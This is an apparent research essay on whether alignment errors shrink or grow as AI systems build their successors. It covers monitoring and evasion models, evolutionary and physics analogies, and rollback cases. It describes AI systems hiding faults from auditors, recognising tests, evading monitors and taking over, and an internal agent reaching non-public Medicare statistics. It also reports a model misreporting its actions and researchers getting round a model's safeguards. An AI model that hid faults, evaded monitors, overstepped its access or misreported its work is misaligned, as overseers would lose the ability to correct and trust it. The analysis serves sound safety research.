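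Researchers could use this setup to measure basin width by giving the AI researcher different amounts of misalignment and letting each improved model become the next researcher. A simpler version, in which small models only write and grade their successors' training examples, would take little compute. Five starting levels of misalignment, with ten copies of each and three rounds, would require 150 training runs. At half an hour per run, that is 75 hours on one processor. But small models cannot do the research that people hope will make self-correction possible, and models that can do it take far more compute to retrain.

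### What the results say about basin width

| Experiment | Starting levels | What the model did | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | One for each model | Wrote the training answers | 60 to 1,000 small updates |
| Sahoo and colleagues | One | Revised its own answers | Up to 20, without retraining |
| Hao and Ho | Varied self-description, not misalignment | Chose from a list | None |
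| Tice and colleagues | Four | Nothing | One |
| Sonnet 5 improving Opus 4.8 | One | Designed the training data | One |

These experiments do not give even a rough range for the threshold, because none of them varied the builder's alignment and then followed its successors. They do suggest that basin width depends on more than the model. The same Qwen3 model became much more compliant with harmful requests under one cue but no more compliant under another. A threshold measured for one way of building successors might not apply to another, so developers who changed their methods would have to measure it again.

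The results also fit the idea that errors grow when nobody checks for them and shrink when a capable builder has good tests for them. A capable builder helps less with faults that have no test. Anthropic found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common across successive released models, but its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. People directed these repairs, as they did in the progress that Leike reported.

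Results from weaker models could be wrong in either direction for more capable ones. A weak model may fail to correct its successor only because it lacks the skill, in which case a stronger model with the same error might succeed. But a weak model may also be too limited to hide a fault or recognise a test, so its successors could appear to recover where a stronger model's successors would only learn to pass the tests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that larger models got worse faster, but only up to 32 billion parameters and for one training method. Researchers could repeat the basin experiment at several levels of capability to see whether the threshold rises or falls. They would still have to extrapolate to the first system more capable than any they had tested.

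## Whether observed misbehaviour shows which course development is on

Developers will have some evidence about succession even if nobody runs a basin experiment. As AI systems take over more of the work, each generation leaves a record of the misbehaviour that people and monitors catch. If this record differs between successions that will end well and those that won't, developers could tell which kind they are in while they can still change course.

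In *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), David Johnston of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, uses a mathematical model to work out how much records of observed misbehaviour would differ between courses of development. The aim is an early-warning system for loss of control, though Johnston does not claim to have built one.

### Two kinds of AI labour

The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to make later systems uncooperative too. The model measures labour in tasks, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes mostly cooperative labour.

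Some uncooperative labour comes from people and cooperative AI systems through leakage, and the rest comes from existing uncooperative labour, a process EleutherAI calls *self-propagation*. Developers catch a fraction of the misbehaviour through monitoring and gradually fix what they catch. Meanwhile, uncooperative systems get better at avoiding detection, and AI work becomes harder to monitor as it grows.

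Time in the model depends on the amount of AI labour, not the calendar. *Parity* is the point at which AI contributes as much as people do to building AI. By EleutherAI's central estimates, monitors now detect misbehaviour in 2.5% of tasks and miss an equal amount, so the true rate is 5%. About 6% of cooperative effort leaks, and uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does. With these values, the uncooperative share of labour eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI counts anything above 10% as high-risk, a limit it calls somewhat arbitrary. Halving leakage or tripling monitoring effort would keep the share below that limit.

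### Reading the record

Because the estimates are so uncertain, EleutherAI drew random values for seven of the model's quantities and ran it many times. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run in 35% of these sampled worlds. The odds change once developers compare the observed rate of misbehaviour with today's:

| When developers check | Worlds that end well if the observed rate is at or below today's | Worlds that end well if it is above today's |
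|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

For these figures to average 35%, the rate at parity can be at or below today's in only about a fifth of the worlds, so it must be above today's in about two-thirds of the worlds that end well. A small rise is therefore weak evidence of trouble, as seeing one lowers the chance of a good outcome only from 35% to 29%.

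A large rise in observed misbehaviour can show which course development is on. In the model, monitors raise no false alarms, so the true rate is at least as high as the observed one. If monitors observe misbehaviour in 20% of tasks, the uncooperative share must be above 10%, however much they miss. A low observed rate does not rule out a high true rate. EleutherAI describes a world in which nearly 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative but monitors catch only about 7% of it, so the observed rate matches today's. It considers such poor monitoring unlikely and estimates that monitors catch between 30% and 90% of misbehaviour. An observed rate of 2.5% would then mean a true rate between 2.8% and 8.3%.

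For every sampled world that ends well, another ends badly even though its observed rate of misbehaviour always stays within two percentage points of the first world's. EleutherAI concludes that a clean record "never certifies safety". Two points is a loose match when the rate is only 2.5%, and precise measurement might separate some of these pairs. But the available data put today's observed rate between 1% and 5%, so developers could not yet tell them apart. The record could still reveal some bad courses. By parity, the observed rate in a third of all the sampled worlds already differs by more than one point from the rate in every world that ends well, so developers in one of those worlds could learn that they were on a bad course.

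The record can contain a warning even though uncooperative systems work on hiding, because they need time to develop ways of hiding and have to operate in the meantime. Suppose monitors catch only 10% of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5% to 50%. The observed rate rises from 0.5% to 5% before the new systems can make monitoring any worse. A gradual increase would produce no such jump. Neither would a system that misbehaved only at a critical moment, because the rate counts all tasks equally.

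The more informative reading may also come too late. If AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI estimates, it would reach five times human labour about a year after the two are equal. A quarter of the sampled worlds that end with more than 20% of labour uncooperative pass that level within about five months of parity.

A warning also helps only if people act on it. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the submersible company OceanGate, which relied on sensors to warn of damage to the hull. An employee named Lochridge objected that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. The submersible later imploded, killing everyone aboard.

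### Why the starting share may not matter

The first system's error decides the outcome in the toy rule. But in EleutherAI's model, with its central estimates, the initial uncooperative share does not affect the final share, because leakage keeps adding uncooperative labour however little there was at the start.

As a simpler example, suppose each generation inherits 80% of its predecessor's uncooperative share and leakage adds 3 percentage points. A succession that starts at 1% reaches 13.5% after ten generations, while one that starts at 50% falls to 18.8%. Both are approaching 15%, where correction removes as much as leakage adds. Halving leakage would halve that level, but a better start would only delay the approach to it.

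If real successions work like this, no starting alignment is enough by itself. Developers would also need to know the rates of leakage and correction, because those determine where the succession settles. EleutherAI therefore rejects the goal of reaching handoff "in good shape". Its model has no single moment of handoff, and the processes that determine the outcome begin before parity and continue long after it.

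*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a similar result, based on a model of oversight and drift. In this model, alignment settles at the strength of oversight divided by the combined strength of oversight and drift. If oversight is three times as strong as drift, alignment ends up at 75% from any starting point. If oversight stops, alignment decays towards zero, even from 100%.

However, these models assume that the rates don't depend on how aligned the builder is. Christiano argued that they do, because a corrigible AI would want to remove errors from its successor. If he is right, a better-aligned first system would pass on fewer errors and correct more of them, so its starting alignment would matter.

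The starting share of uncooperative labour can also matter in EleutherAI's equations. If leakage is 1% and uncooperative labour reproduces 1.2 times as well as cooperative labour, both within the ranges EleutherAI sampled, the equations have a tipping point at an uncooperative share of about 30%. This assumes that EleutherAI's other central values are unchanged and human labour is negligible. A share that starts below the tipping point settles at about 7%, and one that starts above it grows towards 100%.

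*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) has a tipping point for a related reason: the AI population supplies its own monitors. An aligned system gives humans some resources that a misaligned one keeps for itself, so misaligned systems spread unless monitors take enough back. Suppose aligned systems give up 10% of their resources. If every monitor were aligned, monitoring would take an average of 20% of misaligned systems' resources. That share falls in proportion as the misaligned fraction of monitors rises, so once misaligned systems make up half the population, they lose only 10% and begin to take over. Developers could remove this particular tipping point by keeping the monitors independent of the AI population.

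### How far to trust the odds

The figures of 60% and 79% depend on the 35% that EleutherAI started with, which depends on the ranges it chose. A low reading at five times human labour multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about seven. If that multiplier is right, the same reading would raise a starting chance of 10% to 44%, and a starting chance of 70% to 94%. Some of the ranges have little evidence behind them. For example, EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, but says it has no strong reason to prefer a factor of two over a factor of ten.

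The model also keeps leakage constant within each world. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, one generation is suddenly much less aligned than the last. EleutherAI models this as a jump in leakage to 90%, and finds that monitoring and repair would have to become 30 times as productive to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. A good record before such a jump would not help predict it. EleutherAI also found that adding even moderate fluctuations in leakage and self-propagation reduced the share of worlds that end well from 35% to between 25% and 29%.

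More optimistically, most misbehaviour may never reproduce itself. In the model, all of it is self-propagating, but EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, describes today's uncooperative behaviour as almost entirely leakage. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The agents in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* did pass on their aims, but researchers had deliberately made them misaligned, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary misbehaviour would spread.

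The model also assumes that every repair removes the fault, so it leaves out systems that learn to hide the fault instead when developers train them to pass an audit.

EleutherAI predicts that, if policy stays the same, the observed rate of misbehaviour should bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work, probably alongside evidence that misbehaviour is passing between systems. A long period of automation without either would suggest that EleutherAI's model overstates self-propagation.

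### Auditing old models with new tools

EleutherAI argues that deception distorts what monitors see before it changes the rates of leakage and self-propagation, so a better estimate of the true rate of misbehaviour would help developers work out those rates. It proposes improving the estimate by re-auditing old models whenever auditing tools improve. A frozen model cannot learn to evade tools developed later, so better tools should find more and more of its misbehaviour until little remains undetected.

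Suppose developers audit three models over four years. The percentages below are invented and give the share of tasks in each audit where the developers found misbehaviour.

| Model | 2026 audit | 2027 audit | 2028 audit | 2029 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2026 | 2.5% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Released in 2027 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Released in 2028 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.5% |

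Later audits show that the true rate of misbehaviour rose between the 2026 and 2027 models, even though the rate found in each model's release-year audit fell from 2.5% to 2.4% and then 2.3%. Later results for the 2026 model are levelling off near 5%, so its original audit probably caught about half of its misbehaviour. The 2027 model misbehaves in at least 6.2% of tasks.

The columns also show progress on known faults. The 2026 audit finds less misbehaviour in each new model because developers have been fixing what it detects. EleutherAI used real series of this kind from Anthropic's model reports to estimate that known misbehaviour halves about every four months.

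Those reports also support the idea that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same model. When Anthropic tested older models with newer versions of its auditing tool, the models' scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise. But the AI that judged the results also changed each time, so stricter judging could explain some of the increase. The scores are ratings from 1 to 10, so they cannot yet show how often a model actually misbehaves.

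Discoveries might level off because auditors' tools have stopped improving, even if faults remain. EleutherAI would therefore want to see new audits still finding faults in new models while finding little more in old ones. A capable deceiver might be able to produce both results, though it would have to control carefully which faults auditors found. If every audit missed the same faults, the estimate would also be too low.

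Even a good estimate arrives late; in the example, developers don't learn the 2026 model's true rate until 2029. If AI labour doubled every five months, it would grow about 150-fold in those three years. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood systems to develop new ones, which would make late estimates more relevant but probably slow progress. Developers would also have to save each model's weights, its tools and a representative sample of its work. This is hard when agents search the web, because the pages they found may have changed.

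### Thresholds derived from evolution

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives explicit thresholds by treating families of AI systems as populations under natural selection. It calls a system aligned if it spends some of its resources on helping humans, and self-directed if it spends them all on copying itself. Aligned systems therefore have fewer resources for copying themselves, and self-directed systems would normally outcompete them.

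Alignment can still survive if people mainly restore the systems that helped them, because it then works like insurance against failures that hit all copies sharing weights or infrastructure. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2% of AI generations and alignment uses 10% of a system's resources. If people always direct their help correctly and the AI cannot restore itself, selection favours an aligned share of 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%.

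That share falls to zero if people direct their help correctly less than about 86% of the time. Even if they always direct it correctly, the share falls to zero once the AI's own ability to recover reaches about 20% of what people provide. And 20% may not be enough for humans to survive. If aligned work helps people as much as self-directed work harms them, and AI's influence grows without limit, at least half the work has to be aligned.

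The starting mix doesn't affect the long-run share here either, as long as the type of system that selection favours is present at the start, so early observations are misleading. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which systems can replicate. In all three of their cases, the average aligned share was at least 87% over the first 50 AI generations. But the long-run shares were 48%, 38% and 20%, and the populations typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to them.

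Strong penalties can make the record of observed misbehaviour misleading even earlier. In an example where evaluators misjudge 10% of systems, a penalty favours real alignment only if it reduces a misbehaving system's replication by between 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty leaves self-direction advantageous, while a stronger one favours systems that spend resources on appearing aligned, because evaluators sometimes penalise truly aligned systems by mistake.

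Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". Of 400,000 random combinations of input values, 2.4% produced enough alignment for humans. The share rose to 99.7% when Lo and Zhao chose more favourable ranges for four of the inputs. Chance also affects the outcome. In a version of the model where the human population affects how much help people can give, they ran 1,000 simulations with identical input values and starting points, and alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of them.

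To use these thresholds, developers would need to know how often shared failures occur, how much of a disadvantage alignment is, how accurately people reward it, how well AI systems can recover alone, and how AI affects human survival. They could measure some of this. For example, they could disable a shared service in a controlled exercise and see how many agents resume work without human help. They could estimate targeting accuracy from how often auditors misjudge systems and how often institutions support the ones judged aligned. If auditors and institutions are each right 90% of the time, people direct their help correctly in 82% of cases, including those where the two mistakes cancel out. That is below the 86% the example requires.

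The frequency of shared failures is much harder to measure. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures severe enough to eliminate every system except those that people restore. At the 2% rate in their example, such a failure would occur on average once every 50 AI generations, so developers would need hundreds of generations to estimate the rate well.

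## Critical thresholds in physics and epidemiology predicted before they were crossed

Nobody has seen a succession of AIs cross its alignment threshold, but other fields have similar thresholds, where a process dies out on one side and grows on the other. Scientists worked out where some of these thresholds were before anyone crossed them, but they were badly wrong about others.

### Counting neutrons in Chicago

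A uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the chain reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. A larger pile of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rises with size. In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked graphite and uranium in layers until k passed 1.

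The team could predict this because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. Below the threshold, each of these starts a chain with an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k) neutrons. That is 2 neutrons if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. The count is hard to extrapolate because it rises so steeply near the threshold, but its inverse falls smoothly to zero.

The count also depends on the pile's size. If the material were only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, the count at the centre would grow with the square of the radius. The team therefore divided the square of the effective radius by the count. The result would stay constant for such material, but for better material it would fall to zero at the threshold. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, lists the readings. Drawing a straight line through any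 two of them gives a prediction of the critical layer:

| Layers | Readings | Fall per layer | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 390 and 270 | 12.0 | 47.5 |
| 25 and 36 | 270 and 149 | 11.0 | 49.5 |
| 36 and 47 | 149 and 52 | 8.8 | 52.9 |
| 47 and 54 | 52 and 9.5 | 6.1 | 55.6 |

Fermi's own curve reached zero at about the 56th layer. The team added a 57th and first ran the pile on 2 December 1942.

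The first prediction in the table is more than eight layers too low. This error is safe because a builder relying on the prediction would have taken precautions too early. If the curve had bent the other way, predictions from the early readings would have been too high.

Without the counts, the team's prediction would have been much less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, the pile reached the threshold at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments had probably underestimated the material's k by just 0.003 or 0.004.

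The steps were also easy to undo, because cadmium absorbs neutrons and any one of the team's cadmium strips could keep the whole pile below the threshold. Well before adding the critical layer, the team inserted some strips and took them out once a day to check its progress. With all the strips out of the finished pile, k was about 1.0006, and the reaction took about a minute to double because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. The team had also practiced on thirty earlier piles that were too small to sustain a reaction, according to Fermi's account on the Nuclear Museum website.

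### Error correction with faulty parts

Quantum computers are a closer parallel to succession, because the parts that correct errors also make them. They store information in *qubits*, which are easily disturbed. An error-correcting code spreads the information of one *logical* qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for errors. The checks can also go wrong, so adding physical qubits helps only if the code removes more errors than it introduces.

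In 1996, a year after the invention of quantum error correction, physicists proved that a quantum computer can run computations of any length as reliably as anyone likes if the error rates of all its parts are below a threshold, as *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) recounts. Above the threshold, encoding the information does more harm than good, according to *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide.

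One standard version of the proof nests codes inside codes. A code that can correct any single error fails only if at least two occur together, so the failure rate at each level is proportional to the square of the rate at the level below. This has the same form as the toy rule, with levels in place of generations. Physicists can derive this squared relationship from the code's design if errors in different parts are nearly independent, but nobody has derived it for AI systems.

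After proving that a threshold existed, physicists still had to estimate its value. For the surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, a simple model of the errors allows a threshold of up to about 10.9%. By 2010 more realistic calculations put it at about 0.75%. The simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) gave values from 0.502% to 1.140% per operation, depending on the assumptions.

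Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, reported hardware that operated below the threshold. Each time they enlarged the code by one step, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. Their largest code, with 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. If the factor stayed the same, ten more steps would bring that rate below one in a million.

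It might not stay the same. When the team ran a simpler code at larger sizes, its performance was limited by rare events in which errors occurred together, about once an hour, or once in 3 billion cycles. A calculation that treated errors as independent would have missed these events, just as it would miss mistakes shared by several safety checks on an AI. The physicists could run billions of cycles to find the problem, and a failure did no harm.

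### Two mistakes about bombs

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, England, estimated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times as much. Their concept of the threshold was right, but nobody had yet measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and they assumed a value that was much too high. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so an error of about fourfold in the radius accounts for most of the difference.

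Underestimating uranium's critical mass is safe for someone storing it but unsafe for someone planning how much to produce. For AI succession, it is unsafe to overestimate how misaligned a first system can be while its successors stay aligned.

The second mistake concerned the size of an explosion rather than the position of a threshold. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, and fallout reached inhabited islands. They had treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, as almost inert, but fast neutrons in the explosion split it and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

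The designers' calculations left out a reaction that mattered only under the conditions of the test. Gillen fears the same kind of surprise from AI. Fermi's team could have stopped at the 50th layer and revised its estimate, but the designers had no way to stop the explosion partway through and revise theirs.

### The measles forecast of 1967

Epidemics have a threshold for the same reason that chain reactions do. An infection's *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R₀ × (1 − p) others. The infection declines once that number is below 1, which happens when p exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. If R₀ is 4, the threshold is 75%.

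*Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* reports that R₀ for measles is often put at 12 to 18, which gives the frequently cited target of 92% to 95%. But R₀ varies with the setting. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* (Plans-Rubió, 2020) considers values from 6 to 60, for which the formula gives thresholds from 83% to 98%.

A measles vaccine became available in the United States in 1963. In 1967 David Sencer, Bruce Dull and Alexander Langmuir, of the US National Communicable Disease Center, made the case for eradicating measles from the country by the end of that year. Studies had suggested that an immune share of perhaps only 55% would prevent outbreaks. By the formula, this corresponds to an R₀ of about 2.2. Four years later Conrad, Wallace and Witte (1971) published *The epidemiologic rationale for the failure to eradicate measles in the United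 States*. Health authorities did not declare the disease eliminated from the country until 2000.

Before vaccination, measles circulated while only about 10.6% of people were susceptible and about 89% were immune, according to a computer model in *The future of measles in highly immunized populations. A modeling approach* (1984). When a disease persists at a roughly steady level, each case infects about one other person. If people mixed at random, the immune share would therefore have been close to the threshold, and 55% would have been far too low.

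A figure near 55% could still describe the same population if it counted only children, because most of the susceptible people were under ten. If all of them were, and under-tens made up a fifth of the population, about 47% of under-tens would have been immune, compared with 89% of the whole population. Neither figure is a safe target unless it accounts for who infects whom.

Epidemiologists knew about this problem. *Herd Immunity* (Fox, Elveback and colleagues, 1971) discusses measles epidemics in West Africa that continued even though over 90% of the population was immune. Mothers there carried small children to market, which brought many of the remaining susceptible people together.

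Fox and colleagues also simulated what happens when one infected child joins a community with 100 susceptible children. When children met only through rare, random contact, 82% of the simulated outbreaks did not spread, and the largest had four cases. The researchers then added families, play groups and a nursery school attended by 40 of the children, while keeping the number of susceptible children the same. In this version, 73% of the outbreaks infected at least 40 children and the rest hardly spread. Near such a threshold, one harmless outbreak is poor evidence that the next will be harmless.

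Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in a guide also called *Herd Immunity*, give a simpler example with two groups. Each high-risk case infects five high-risk people, and each low-risk case infects one low-risk person. The formula gives a threshold of 80% if vaccination is random. If the high-risk group is a fifth of the population, vaccinating 80% of that group, or 16% of everyone, would be enough in theory. But if 60% of high-risk people and 85% of low-risk people are immune, each high-risk case still infects two others, so an epidemic could occur even though 80% of the whole population is immune.

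Better data on contacts improve predictions, but only to a limited extent. *Combining serological and contact data to derive target immunity levels* adjusted measurements of immunity in 17 countries for how much different age groups mix. The adjusted levels correctly predicted whether a country would have measles outbreaks in the following decade about 70% of the time.

People also change their behaviour as the threshold gets closer. Fine and colleagues point out that each person has less reason to accept the cost or inconvenience of a vaccine when a disease becomes rare, and they warn managers of vaccination programmes to be wary of target thresholds. The United States lost its measles elimination status in 2026, after the disease had begun to spread continuously there again.

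### Slow recovery as a warning

Scheffer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that some systems show warning signs before a tipping point, even when nobody knows the law that governs them. The main sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the tipping point.

Fermi's pile also responded more slowly near its critical point. With one of the control strips 10 centimetres from its critical position, the reaction took about 23 minutes to respond, and at 1 centimetre it took about four hours. The toy rule also slows near its threshold. An error of 0.10 halves in one generation, but an error of 0.18 falls by only a tenth.

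Suppose a share r of any disturbance remains at the next observation, while new random disturbances keep arriving. The variance of the readings is then proportional to 1 / (1 − r²), which rises from 1.3 when r is 0.5 to 5.3 when r is 0.9 and about 50 when r is 0.99. The correlation between one reading and the next equals r, so it rises too. An observer can therefore look for growing variance or correlation without knowing what causes either.

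Rising variance can be a false alarm, because variance also grows when disturbances get larger. The warning can also fail to appear, since a big enough shock can push a system past its tipping point while it is still recovering quickly. In 2010 the ecologists Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed that some model ecosystems can shift abruptly with no warning of this kind. Hastings and Carl Boettiger later showed that researchers who study only systems that collapsed can find apparent warnings even when the collapse was pure chance, which biases the historical evidence.

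These signals are especially weak for succession because the records are short. With n observations, the standard error of r is roughly the square root of (1 − r²) / n. If r is 0.8, the standard error after ten generations is about 0.19, which is too large to tell 0.8 from 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 144 generations.

Instead of waiting for natural disturbances, developers could deliberately build versions of a system with small errors and measure how much of each error remains in the successor. Under the toy rule, 25% remains from an error of 0.05 and 50% from an error of 0.10. A straight line through those points reaches 100% at an error of 0.20, which is the threshold. Two experiments well inside the basin would therefore locate its edge without the failed successions that the basin-width experiment needs.

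This works only with very accurate measurements. If developers knew the starting errors exactly but could measure the successors' errors only to within 0.01, the two readings would be compatible with a threshold as low as 0.14 or with no threshold at all. Starting errors of 0.10 and 0.15 would instead narrow the range to between 0.17 and 0.34. As in Chicago, the estimate improves as the experiments approach the threshold, but the chance of crossing it by accident also rises.

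### What made the successes possible

Four conditions distinguish the successes from the failures. In the successes, the scientists knew the law that governed the process, could measure a warning signal before the threshold, moved in small steps they could reverse, and studied something that did not react to being measured.

| Case | Known law | Precursor signal | Small, reversible steps | No reaction to measurement |
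|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | Yes | Neutron counts | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum error correction | Yes, for independent errors | Change in error rate with code size | Yes | Yes |
| Frisch and Peierls | Yes, with a wrong constant | None available in 1940 | Not tried | Yes |
| Castle Bravo | Missed a reaction | None during the explosion | No | Yes |
| Measles in 1967 | Too simple | Immune share | Partly | No |
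| AI succession | No | Possible but untested | Only before handoff | No |

The reactor team's estimates of the critical size were well off, so it did not fully meet the first condition. It compensated by tracking the signal and moving in small steps. AI developers who lack a law might hope to do the same, but they would need a reason to believe that their readings will keep following the same curve.

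*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) contains one candidate for a law. It defines a reproduction number for AI research by comparing how much each gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. This is a threshold in the growth of capability, and the model contains no measure of alignment. Alignment errors could grow or shrink on either side of the threshold.

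The model still matters for succession, because faster growth in capability could make the alignment threshold move faster. In the model, crossing its own threshold could also be hard to notice. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and each improvement takes half a year to feed back into research, a small extra gain would take about 1.9 years to double, even at the highest possible speed of research. Burtsev therefore warns that progress just past the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration, and that rapid progress doesn't prove that a system has crossed it.

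Companies also learn from each other, so they may cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.2 from each of the other two. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Burtsev says nobody has directly estimated the model's main quantities, so nobody can yet say how close AI research is to its threshold.

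### Applying the reactor method to succession

The argument for the analogy is that anything that copies itself tends to die out if it leaves fewer than one copy on average, whether it is a neutron, an infection or a fault in an AI system. Developers could plant harmless faults in an AI, let it build a successor, and count how many copies the successor inherits.

Developers could then reduce human review gradually, the way Fermi's team added layers. Suppose each planted fault leaves an average of 0.3 copies when people review all of the AI's changes, and 0.6 when they review half. If the relationship is linear, a fault would leave 0.9 copies when people review nothing. Faults would still die out after handoff, though slowly. Developers would have learned this while they could still restore full review.

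The prediction is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the second reading had been 0.7, the prediction would have been 1.1, and faults would multiply. If copies occur at random and independently, developers would need about 230 planted faults to measure 0.6 to within 0.1. The prediction would then be uncertain by at least 0.2, so it could not be shown to be below 1. Halving the uncertainty would take about 920 planted faults.

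The average can also hide a dangerous kind of fault, as it did with high-risk groups. Suppose 90% of faults leave an average of 0.2 copies and 10% leave 1.5. The overall average is 0.33, but the faults that leave 1.5 will spread. Developers would have to measure each kind separately, and they could miss a kind they had not thought of, as the designers of Castle Bravo missed a reaction.

The main argument against the analogy is that an AI can react to the experiment, whereas neutrons behave the same whether or not anyone counts them. An AI that recognises a planted fault might remove it and leave a natural one in place, and developers would then wrongly conclude that faults die out. Current models often recognise tests, so developers could not assume that the experiment would go unnoticed. People also react to vaccination programmes, but they rarely have a reason to make an epidemic look smaller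 than it is.

Fermi's team added layers of much the same material, so they could infer a lot about the 50th layer from the 40th. In a succession of AIs, the builder changes every generation, and a more capable one may pass on faults at a different rate, so developers would have to repeat the measurements for each new builder. They could reasonably treat a high copying rate as a reason to keep reviewing, since a well-aligned AI would have little reason to fake one. A low rate would justify less review only if they had separate evidence that the AI treats planted faults the same way as its own.

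## Whether a misaligned generation could be rolled back

Fermi's team could approach the critical layer safely because it could undo each step. The equivalent for a succession of AIs is *rollback*, withdrawing a generation and returning to an earlier one. If rollback always worked, developers could find the threshold by trial. Under the toy rule, a first system with an error of 0.40 builds a successor with an error of 0.80. Developers who saw this could withdraw both systems and train a new first system with an error of 0.10, whose successor would have an error of 0.05. They would know that the threshold was between 0.10 and 0.40, and they could continue from the better system without locating the threshold more precisely. Yudkowsky's premise of a single critical try would be false, because developers would lose only time and money when a generation failed.

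Rollback depends on five conditions:

1. Someone notices the fault in time.
2. The developers have kept an earlier model that they can trust.
3. The data, code and notes that the bad generation produced are clean, or people can clean them.
4. Someone has the authority and the will to act.
5. The system does not resist.

### How long faults go unnoticed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began.

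OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because the public was using the model, and anyone who reads the answers can see it. Its tests before release had missed the problem. None of the tests that decide a release tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results and later called that the wrong decision.

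Misbehaviour by a model used inside a company can take much longer to find. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The delay was therefore six to eight weeks. OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing billions of earlier agent runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

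The Australian government took even longer to find out. OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident. Staff saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI says the agent did not reach personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough".

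Tests can also reveal a fault before release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. In some tests, it also misreported what it had done.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was different because nobody had found the model misaligned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against misuse. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone.

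| Case | Start | Discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Release began 24 April 2025 | Clear by 27 April | Rollback on 28 and 29 April |
| Claude Fable 5 | Released 9 June 2026 | Government aware by 12 June | Suspended 12 June, controls lifted after 18 days, back on 1 July |
| Medicare access | 18 June 2026 | August, by the 12th | Australia notified on 10 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | Internal tests before release | Cancellation announced 28 September 2026 |

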